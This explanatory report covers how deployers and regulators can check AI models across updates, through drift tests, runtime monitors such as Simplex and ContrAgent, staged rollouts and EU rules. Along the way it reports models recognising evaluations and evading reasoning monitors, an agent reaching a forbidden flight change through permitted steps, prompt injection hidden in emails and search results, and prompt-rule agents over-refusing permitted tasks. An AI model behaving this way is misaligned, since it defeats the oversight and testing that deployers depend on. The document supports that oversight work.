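Nobody can confirm in advance that conditions will change slowly enough for the proof to apply. The method also needs correct answers for every new batch of cases, which a deployer can't always get. For example, a retailer can look up whether a refund was due but may never find out whether a piece of advice was good.

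### Changes that nobody announces

A gate is useful only if the deployer knows an update has happened. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, although no new version had appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults in the company's systems: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

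InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline in Claude's performance looked at first like ordinary variation. Anthropic announced on 12 September that engineers had found the causes, and it closed the case on 17 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Although Anthropic had the weights, the tests and the server records, it admitted that it had missed the problems for too long.

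A deployer would need a lot of data to notice such a fault from falling quality. The misrouting affected at most 16% of requests. Suppose the normal failure rate was 5% and those requests failed 10 percentage points more often. The overall rate would rise to 6.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a deployer would need about 2,600 graded requests from before the change and as many from after it.

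Checking whether the model has changed at all takes less testing. The deployer sends the same short prompts at regular intervals, stores the answers with the date and model name, and tests whether the mix of answers has shifted. Prompts that draw a nearly even mix of answers work best. If the share of "yes" answers to a question moves from 50% to 60%, about 400 one-word answers from each period give the same 80% chance of detecting the shift. A prompt that always gets the same answer might not reveal the change. The test also needs a low false alarm rate, because a daily test with a 5% rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

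An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. Chishti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, although the version had not changed. New formatting around good code could cause the same fall. After an alarm, the deployer still has to run its acceptance tests and read some of the failures.

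### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers, which is becoming less certain. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, mostly in unusual scenarios. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but concluded that its tests needed to be more realistic.

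GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention that it was being evaluated, according to the AI publication Transformer. It may recognise evaluations more often than it mentions them, because it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way about the model's alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

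Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A large test can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a deployer's 2,995 tests and might behave differently in real use. In the worst case, only the other 300 or so tests provide evidence about real use, and finding no failures in them rules out failure rates of 1% or more, instead of 0.1% or more.

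Deployers have an advantage here because they can replay real customer messages with real documents and tools. Made-up names or placeholder order numbers could still let the model recognize the test. Most deployers have no real dangerous requests to replay, so they have to invent them.

A deployer also sees only the finished product, where a filter can hide a change in the underlying model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that OpenAI supplied with its separate biological filters switched off. This variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which provided a new variant that refused every such request.

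Every variant with the full safeguards refused every test question. Only the outside testers had a version without the filters, so a customer running the same questions would have recorded a perfect score and missed the loss.

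## Can checks during operation catch what the update check misses?

A retailer that cannot rule out rare refund mistakes by testing can still rely on the refund limit in its payment software. This is enforcement, which requires no proof about the model, but somebody has to make sure that the surrounding software works and has a safe action available when it intervenes. Verification shows that the model itself keeps a guarantee, and somebody has to repeat it after every update.

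Zheng and colleagues describe the aim as limiting what a learned controller may do, not making it fully verifiable. Language-model agents provide a further reason to enforce limits during operation. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), engineers can verify a fixed workflow before deployment, but an agent makes up its plan as it goes, so there is no finished plan to verify. A monitor can check each action in milliseconds as it comes.

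### A trusted controller in reserve

The best-known design for enforcement was a response to a problem with updates. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a process improvement its own researchers had demonstrated. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change it had stopped production.

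Critical systems often run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. That protects against a broken computer but not against a bad update. If engineers update one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the update has no effect. If they update two and the new version has a bug, the two buggy copies outvote the old one. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

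Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, allows the old and new controllers to disagree. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe its three parts:

- The advanced controller normally runs the machine. It may be new, complicated and unverified.
- The baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have certified that it keeps the machine within a safe region.
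- The decision module, also certified, watches the machine and hands control to the baseline controller if the machine could leave the safe region before the next check.

The decision module must switch early enough for the baseline controller to succeed. Suppose an untested controller drives the car from the braking example towards a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s. The module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car can accelerate by at most 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car reaches 15.2 m/s and travels 1.5 metres before the next check. It then travels 4.6 metres while the brakes take effect and 15.2² / (2 × 5) = 23.1 metres while braking. The module must therefore switch at the current check if the obstacle is less than 29.2 metres away. This distance depends on the brakes and the road but not on the controller's code, so it remains valid when someone replaces the controller.

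Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the controller while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the architecture to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

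A certified baseline controller can be hard to obtain. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the baseline controller is safe. In one of their case studies, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The checks still have to predict where each command would lead, which is possible for an aircraft but much harder for a conversation.

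When a system has several components, they may have to switch to their baseline controllers at the same time. Phan and colleagues use a small rover with one component for planning and another for navigation. If the battery runs low, the planner's baseline controller sends the rover back to the last power station. That controller relies on a guarantee that the return trip will use no more energy than the outward trip. Only the baseline controller for navigation provides that guarantee, so both components have to switch together.

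Suppose the rover leaves the station with 100 units of energy and uses at most 2 between checks. It must turn back once it has used more than 48, because by the next check it could have used more than half.

The same problem arises when a deployer updates two components and then rolls back only one, because the resulting combination may be unchecked. Sha and colleagues switch such components to their new versions together and return all of them to the old versions if any switch fails.

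### Blocking a refund before it happens

ContrAgent, software by Xiao and colleagues, enforces contracts on an agent's tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as pay a refund. Each contract is a formula in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. ContrAgent turns the formula into an automaton, a simple program that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the calls. The check doesn't use a language model.

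The order of the calls matters because a single call rarely breaks a rule, as *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out. For example, a refund may be allowed after an approval but forbidden before it.

In Xiao and colleagues' example, the agent needs an approval before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The automaton has to remember only whether an approval has occurred:

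| Proposed call | No approval yet | Approval recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Pass, and record it | Pass |
| Refund of $42 or less | Block | Pass |
| Refund above $42 | Block | Block |
| Anything else | Pass | Pass |

Suppose the agent has an approval and proposes a $50 refund. ContrAgent blocks the call before it reaches the payment software, removes it from the record and tells the agent which contract the call broke. The agent can then propose $42, or the retailer can send such cases to a human.

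This contract limits the amount of each refund but not the number of refunds, so an agent could pay $42 twice. ContrAgent can count calls, so a second rule allowing only one refund per session would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the problem to write that rule.

ContrAgent runs one automaton for the assumption and another for the guarantee, so it can intervene either when the policy service supplies an invalid refund limit or when the agent exceeds a valid one. Its verdict shows which of the two happened.

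Blocking works only for safety properties, such as the refund limit. It cannot enforce a duty to send a confirmation after every refund, because the confirmation could always come later. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still does not carry them out.

### The same contract on a different model

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which simulates customer service in seven settings, including a bank and a hotel. The written rules permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

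| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The agent with rules in its prompt refused many tasks that the rules allowed, especially when there were many rules. With ten or more, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

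When the agent ran on a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the same contracts, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the rules in the prompt now stopped only 45%. The contracts carry over because they refer to tools, amounts and permissions, not to anything inside the model. But the agent with ContrAgent completed only 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%. A retailer could therefore keep its refund contract when its hosted model changes, but would still have to test whether the new model can complete the permitted tasks.

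The contract also depends on the tools staying the same. If a developer renames the refund tool or adds a tool that issues store credit, a rule about the old refund tool no longer covers every payment. An agent can also reach a forbidden result through permitted actions, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it upgraded the passenger's cabin so it could change the flights.

The 98% figure may overstate coverage. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded sessions in which agents had broken the rules, the contracts caught about 75%. The share for Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 54.7%. These recordings came from other runs, so the figures do not contradict each other. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to gaps in the contracts, because correcting the most influential input to the checks raised the share caught by only 0.3 points. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms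 in under 1% of safe sessions.

Enforcement can also make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short checks on a call's details and the database raised the share of tasks an agent completed, because they blocked mistakes that would have made a task impossible to finish.

Replaying recorded sessions gives a deployer another local check. In a test of telecom customer service, OpenAI's o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the sessions it finished with the correct result. A test that checks only the final result would pass all of these sessions. A retailer can run its contracts over sessions from the old and new models and compare which rules each model breaks.

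### Watching the assumption

A developer can prove a guarantee in the laboratory, but it cannot prove there that the deployer's surroundings will meet the assumption. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, therefore leave the assumption to a monitor that runs after deployment. The component and its monitor together satisfy

(A ⇒ G) and (¬A ⇒ alarm).

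The guarantee holds whenever the assumption does, and the monitor should raise an alarm when the assumption fails. Whether the monitor can do this depends on the data it receives.

Their example is a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. Each line of input should contain a time, a latitude and a longitude. They wrote two versions. One reads the numbers one at a time, and the other reads a whole line and uses its first three numbers.

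Now suppose someone upgrades the sensor, and it adds the altitude to every line:

- 0, 40.0, −75.0, 120
- 10, 40.1, −75.0, 121

The line-by-line version ignores the altitude and works correctly. The other version takes 120 as the time of the second point, 10 as its latitude and 40.1 as its longitude, which moves the traveller from Philadelphia to Ethiopia. All three values are within their permitted ranges, so the monitor raises no alarm until the next point, whose time would be −75, which is out of range.

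If the sensor instead stops sending line breaks, the version that reads single numbers is unaffected. The line-by-line version treats the entire journey as one line and reads only the first point, so it calculates the wrong distance. Its monitor raises no alarm because that point is valid.

No rule about individual points could detect this violation, because the missing points never reach the part of the program that the monitor checks. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding the total number of points to the end of the input so that the monitor can detect whether any are missing.

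Similarly, a language model may receive an outdated or shortened refund policy that looks valid, with nothing in the text to show that the last page is missing. The retailer can check this outside the model by comparing the text with the current policy on file before each request. It can also check that only approved tools are connected. But if the filter belongs to the host, the retailer may be unable to confirm that it is still on.

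### Bringing in an update by stages

A monitor can also miss a bad update when each action looks acceptable by itself. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot whose new gripping module uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. The new module succeeds more often, and every grip stays below the force limit. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for returning to the old version relied on the alignment check.

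They therefore compare each new version with the old one in four ways before it can run:

- **Interface:** can the rest of the system still call it correctly?
- **Policy:** do the existing rules cover everything it is able to do?
- **Behaviour:** does it fail, retry or cause anomalies more often?
- **Recovery:** can the system still stop it safely and restore the old version?

A version that passes goes to a sandbox, an isolated environment with test tasks and deliberate disturbances. It then goes through a shadow run, in which it receives the same live input as the old version but controls nothing. If the results are good enough, the system activates the new version, monitors it and rolls it back if its behaviour deteriorates. Sha and colleagues used a simple form of the shadow run in 1995, letting a new controller calculate its output and waiting for the output to settle before using it.

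Qin and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They ran six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. The table gives the averages for the final round.

| Approach | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every new version | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Upgrade by stages | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

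The spread of the results suggests that the 60% means nine of the 15 runs activated an unsafe version in that round. The staged procedure prevented this, but it gained only 1.9 points over never upgrading, compared with 7.4 for installing everything. The difference in task success between the two upgrade approaches could be due to chance (p = 0.094), and Qin and colleagues estimate that they would need 25 to 30 seeds to find out.

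The first four checks caught 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 harmless ones. The researchers had designed the faults around these checks, so the result is weaker evidence that the checks would catch other faults. When the pass marks were lowered by 10%, the checks caught half as many faulty versions, and when they were raised by 10%, the checks caught all 24. Unsafe activations stayed at zero in both cases, which suggests that the later stages made up for weaker screening.

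Of the regressions that the sandbox or shadow runs detected, 40% appeared only in the shadow runs. These included every case in which a new version kept retrying a failed action, a fault that depended on the timing of live input. The live input was also simulated, so the share could be quite different on a real robot.

Rollback worked in 79.8% of cases according to the paper's abstract, and 79.6% according to its detailed results. About one attempt in five therefore failed, even though the simulator could restore an earlier state instantly, which a real arm holding something heavy might not be able to do. Qin and colleagues calculated that rollback would have succeeded only 58.3% of the time without the recovery check, but they based this figure on existing recordings and did not rerun the experiment.

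A retailer can test a new hosted model in a shadow run by sending it real customer messages and storing its replies without showing them to anyone. The retailer has to intercept the new model's tool calls, or a customer could get two refunds, one from each model. It can also compare the models only one reply at a time, because the customer sees only the old model's replies. If the old model asks for a photograph and the new one asks for an order number, the customer's next message will respond to the request for a photograph.

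Once the developer has retired the old model, the retailer needs another fallback, such as a simple refund form or human staff. It also needs enough staff to handle the sudden increase in requests if a monitor stops the agent altogether.

### Harm that a monitor cannot stop

Returning to the old version of the software doesn't recover money an agent has paid to the wrong customer or a file it has deleted. For this reason, ContrAgent checks a tool call before it runs. It can also withhold a tool's result from the agent afterwards, but Xiao and colleagues note that this does not undo the tool's effects. A retailer can hold large refunds for a day so that a later alarm can still stop the payment.

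Harm from a model's text is harder to stop because there may be no action to block. When OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, users had already read the model's answers, and a rule about tool calls would not have blocked those answers.

Xiao and colleagues measured how often this gap matters in attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries or search results. Across recorded attacks on 22 models, their contracts cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks the contracts missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others put the attacker's message in its reply.

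An agent that invents a bereavement discount causes harm the same way. The retailer can reduce this risk by having the agent fetch refund terms with a tool that inserts the official wording, which software can check. The agent could still contradict that wording in its next sentence, and catching the contradiction requires a filter or an AI judge, with the uncertainty described earlier.

Monitors need updates too. A retailer has to revise its contracts when its refund policy or tools change, and a mistake in the revision affects every conversation. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to help write their contracts and had people inspect them before use. They leave fully automatic translation of policies to future work. Their monitor also relies on the surrounding software to report every event correctly, so an update to that software could cause the monitor to miss events. Qin and colleagues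 note that badly chosen thresholds can also cause failures, and recommend that a system restrict a new version or ask for review when it is uncertain.

A fixed set of rules is at least easier to retest than a model. ContrAgent always gives the same verdict on the same record, so the retailer can replay a month of stored sessions through the old and new contracts and read every case where the verdicts differ. The retailer should do this before changing the model. If it replaces the contracts and the model on the same day and blocked refunds fall, it can't tell whether the agent has improved or the monitor has stopped working.

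## What must each party hand over, and what does the law require?

A retailer can enforce its own refund rules, but it can rely on the developer's tests only if it knows what the developer tested and under what conditions. The developer does not know what the retailer's customers ask or how the model fails them. The table lists what each party would have to hand over for the refund agent.

| Who supplies it | Information | Example | What the other party can check |
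|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Exact version | Weights, numerical precision and filter | Whether the running model is the one tested |
| Developer | Assumptions | Full policy in the prompt, filter on, approved tools only | Whether the product meets them |
| Developer | A result for each guarantee | 2 invented policies in 4,000 test conversations, with the grader's version | Whether the guarantee is strong enough |
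| Developer | Permitted changes | The retailer may edit the tone of replies but not fine-tune | Whether a planned change voids the guarantee |
| Deployer | Operating conditions | Languages, usual requests, connected tools | Whether the tests covered this kind of use |
| Deployer | Its own changes | A new adapter or document collection | Whether the old results still apply |
| Deployer | Incident data | The conversation in which the agent invented a discount, with the settings in force | Whether a guarantee failed or an assumption did |

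The results need numbers. "The model passed our safety tests" could refer to 300 tests or 30,000, which rule out very different failure rates.

### What model cards leave out

Developers who publish a model's weights usually describe the model in a model card, a format that Google researchers proposed in 2019. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety information, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

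Even the 75.2% figure probably makes the cards look better than they are, because the analysis searched for safety-related keywords and a card may count without reporting a single test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often give only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", and rarely explain how the developer tested the model, what failures it saw or which attacks weakened the safeguards. A deployer can't turn such a general warning into a local check.

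Popular models are no better documented. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance information a model card contained, while which developer published the model mattered a great deal.

Cards also tend to omit which other models were used to train the model they describe. Developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new model may then inherit the existing model's refusal patterns. Two models from different companies may therefore share weaknesses, which matters to a retailer that uses one to check the other.

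An acceptable use policy could state part of a contract's assumption, but it might not be legally binding. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which let people use and modify the model for any purpose. A separate policy that forbids some uses conflicts with such a licence, and Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce the policy.

A proposed "safety card" would list a model's ancestors, the sources of its safety training and its known failures under realistic misuse. Scores on safety tests would be optional. A deployer with a contract needs those scores most, because they measure how strong each guarantee is, though the card's priorities make sense for tracing where a model came from.

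### Proving that a test took place

A developer writes its own model card and has an incentive to make itself look good. A digital signature would show who wrote the card but not whether the tests took place. It is hard to let the deployer check by repeating the tests, because the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the testers want to keep their questions secret.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. For a safety test, it could work like this:

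1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight.
2. An independent testing body publishes a fingerprint of its questions and grading rules.
3. Whoever runs the test produces a proof that the model with the first fingerprint achieved, say, 98% on the test with the second.
4. The deployer checks the proof without seeing the weights or the questions.

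As with proof-carrying code, checking a proof is much easier than producing one. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each take about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations. The proof has to account for all of them, so producing it takes far more computing than generating the answers. If a language model grades the answers, the proof has to cover that model's calculations too.

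Attested hardware requires much less computation. Some processors have a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer sends in the encrypted model, the testing body sends in the encrypted questions, and the processor signs a statement of which program it ran on which files. The test runs at close to normal speed, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has found a way into the protected area.

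Neither method shows that the test questions were good. A developer could run the same test twenty times, with different random choices in the answers, and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the random choices and the number of runs beforehand. A customer of a hosted service also needs evidence that the tested model is the one answering its requests. A proof about an earlier test doesn't provide that evidence unless the hardware also attests to which model is in use.

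### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to let makers of medical devices update their AI without asking for permission each time. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes its planned changes when it first applies to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

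- the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their likely effects

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new application for each one.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every year on scans from the same types of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least as many tumours as the original in 2,000 fresh scans and raise no more false alarms than the original did. The plan would not cover a version for a new type of scanner, however well that version performed.

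This is close to the division of work in an assume-guarantee contract. The regulator examines the method once, and the maker then runs a limited check on each update. Unlike a certified region, the plan does not prove that every permitted version is safe, so its value depends on the tests. Comparing each update with the original keeps small losses from adding up. The plan belongs to the device's maker, so a hospital that fine-tunes the software itself can't rely on it for its own changes.

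Carmakers work under a similar arrangement. UN Regulation 156, which governs vehicle software updates in the many countries that apply it, requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing updates. Before sending one out, the manufacturer must identify which other systems depend on the updated one, confirm that the update suits the configuration of the target vehicles, and assess whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to those authorities. The regulation therefore requires a form of compatibility check but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

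### When an update makes a new system

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a system or model on the market) must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. The list of high-risk uses covers a retailer's recruitment software but not its refund agent.

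*Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn while in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance are not substantial modifications. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

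The EU's general guide to product rules, known as the Blue Guide, says that a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. For most listed high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside examiner. The Act therefore allows a provider to reuse old evidence, but somebody still has to work out which aspects an update leaves unchanged, and this is the difficult part when the product is a language model.

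*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the rules to a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one and accuracy changes significantly, whether the change counts under the Act depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. A vendor can therefore save work later by describing future changes broadly at the start. CERRE, whose series had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, wants the European Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

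A change of purpose can count even if the software stays the same. A company that uses a general chatbot service to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In contract terms, the component is the same but its environment has changed, and the old guarantee did not cover hiring.

The rules work less well when several systems depend on one another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk from an operation and another to warn if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second system reacts sooner for patients the first rates as high-risk. The maker of the first system then retrains it on newer patients, within a plan declared in advance, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly people.

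The update is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose the old version rated 20% of patients as high-risk and the new one rates only 12% as high-risk. The alarm system would use its looser settings for many patients it used to monitor closely, although nobody had validated it for that. An assume-guarantee contract would record the alarm system's assumption about the risk scores, and the hospital could check the new scores against that assumption before installing the update. An advance plan that covers only one system would not need to include that check.

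### What suppliers have to pass on

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, sets out suppliers' duties to each other. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system into one, becomes the new provider. The original provider must then give that company the technical documentation it needs, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing.

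The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help they will give it. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum for breaches of the high-risk rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue.

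The written agreement is the closest thing in the Act to an assume-guarantee contract. It must specify what the supplier will share, but it does not have to include a promise about how the model will behave.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have duties even if nobody uses the model for a high-risk purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must tell companies that build on the model about its intended tasks, permitted uses, technical requirements, and training and testing data. Detailed test results go in a separate file that developers give to the authorities on request, so a retailer is not necessarily entitled to see them.

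Even the required information can be difficult to get. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and struggled to make sure it received the documentation from OpenAI. The company concluded that it was not the provider of a new model because it had changed only prompts and documents, but it decided to keep its own technical records anyway.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

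| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaking those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

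Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Companies don't have to reassess products that work, but they also have a reason to put off improvements. A vendor with an old recruitment system could avoid the full rules for years by not changing the system's design.

### When the developer changes its own model

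For general-purpose models, the Act treats developers and their customers differently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, including compression and merging, as part of the same model's life. The developer must keep the documentation up to date. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also keep assessing that risk.

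The preliminary guidelines would have treated a developer's own modification as a distinct model if it used enough compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under the final version, a model can keep its legal identity even if its behaviour changes a great deal. A deployer should therefore not assume that "the same model" in a legal document means the same weights.

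Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Under the Code, a developer can do without the outside evaluators otherwise called for if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must normally have been through the full risk assessment. The new one must raise no materially different risks, score no higher on quick tests of dangerous abilities, and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous.

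The shortcut resembles refinement, because a conclusion about the earlier model carries over to the new one if the new one is no worse in the relevant respects. Anthropic's reuse of its Fable 5 assessment for Claude Opus 5 followed similar reasoning. Quick tests of ability don't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, so the last condition has to catch any loss of safeguards, but that condition covers only differences the developer knows about or could foresee. A customer usually can't use the shortcut, because it requires detailed knowledge of both models.

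California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The Act does not define that phrase, so developers have to judge for themselves which updates need a report.

### One third of the original computing

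Under the European Commission's guidelines, a customer that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing the developer used to train the original.

The Commission gives several reasons:

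- Not every change to a product makes it a new product, and companies should be able to adapt models without taking on all of a developer's duties.
- A change this large probably alters the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not have foreseen.
- It probably also uses a lot of new data, which copyright holders and others may want to know about.
- Training a larger model on the same data takes more computing, so a fixed limit would treat models of different sizes unequally.

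Customers often don't know how much compute the developer used to train the model. If they can't estimate it, they use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, the real threshold is 2 × 10²⁶, but a customer who can't estimate the training compute has to use about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 60 times lower.

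The threshold is a very poor test of safety. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a customer that retrained all the weights would need about 5 trillion more to reach a third. The 100 harmless examples that made Llama 3.1 8B so much easier to attack might contain 20,000 tokens, and ten passes through them would use only one 25-millionth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the amount of computing is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

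The threshold makes more sense as a documentation rule, because a customer that crosses it has to document only its changes and new training data. The exception is a customer that modifies a model with systemic risk, which must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and says it may revise its approach.

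The guidelines call the threshold only "indicative", so a fine-tune that used less compute than the threshold but removed a powerful model's safeguards against weapons requests could still make its author a provider. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible and says that customers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

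Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computing threshold with an examination of the new risks that a modification creates or increases. This would catch small but dangerous changes but create more work for everyone who fine-tunes a model. They also argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under EU product liability law and be liable for its defects.

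### Who is responsible for smaller changes

Almost all fine-tuning falls below the threshold, where the guidelines don't specify who must keep the model's documentation up to date. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original developer remains responsible unless the customer sells the modified model under its own name. That responsibility would be hard to meet, because the Act does not require customers to tell the developer what they have changed. A developer that publishes its weights may never learn that someone has fine-tuned them.

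The guidelines also don't specify whether repeated changes add up to make a customer a provider. If a customer retrains a model every month with 5% of the computing used to train it originally, the total passes a third in the seventh month. Orrick advises customers to keep a running total. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, who counts as having made the change depends on the case, and partly on who controls the weights.

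Orrick recommends that developers fill the gap with contract terms. Customers would report their modifications promptly, supply documentation, allow audits and accept limits on the kinds of fine-tuning they do. These terms would give the developer much of what the table at the start lists for the deployer to supply. But they protect the developer, so a retailer would have to negotiate for test results and notice of changes in return.

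Such terms are harder to combine with open publication. A developer of a free and open-source model is exempt from some documentation duties only if anyone may use, modify and share the model freely, although the Commission accepts some restrictions for safety. This condition makes it hardest for open-source developers to demand information about what customers do to their models, even though they know the least about it.

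Hacker and Holweg would divide the testing the same way as the work. The developer would test the original model with standard methods and publish the results, and the customer would test its adapted version in the setting where it will be used. They also suggest keeping a copy of the original so that, if the adapted model gives a harmful answer, the parties can send the same request to both versions under the same conditions. If the original responds well, the fault probably lies in the adaptation. A customer that keeps a copy of the original weights can make this comparison at any time, but one that fine-tuned a hosted model can make it only until the developer retires the original.
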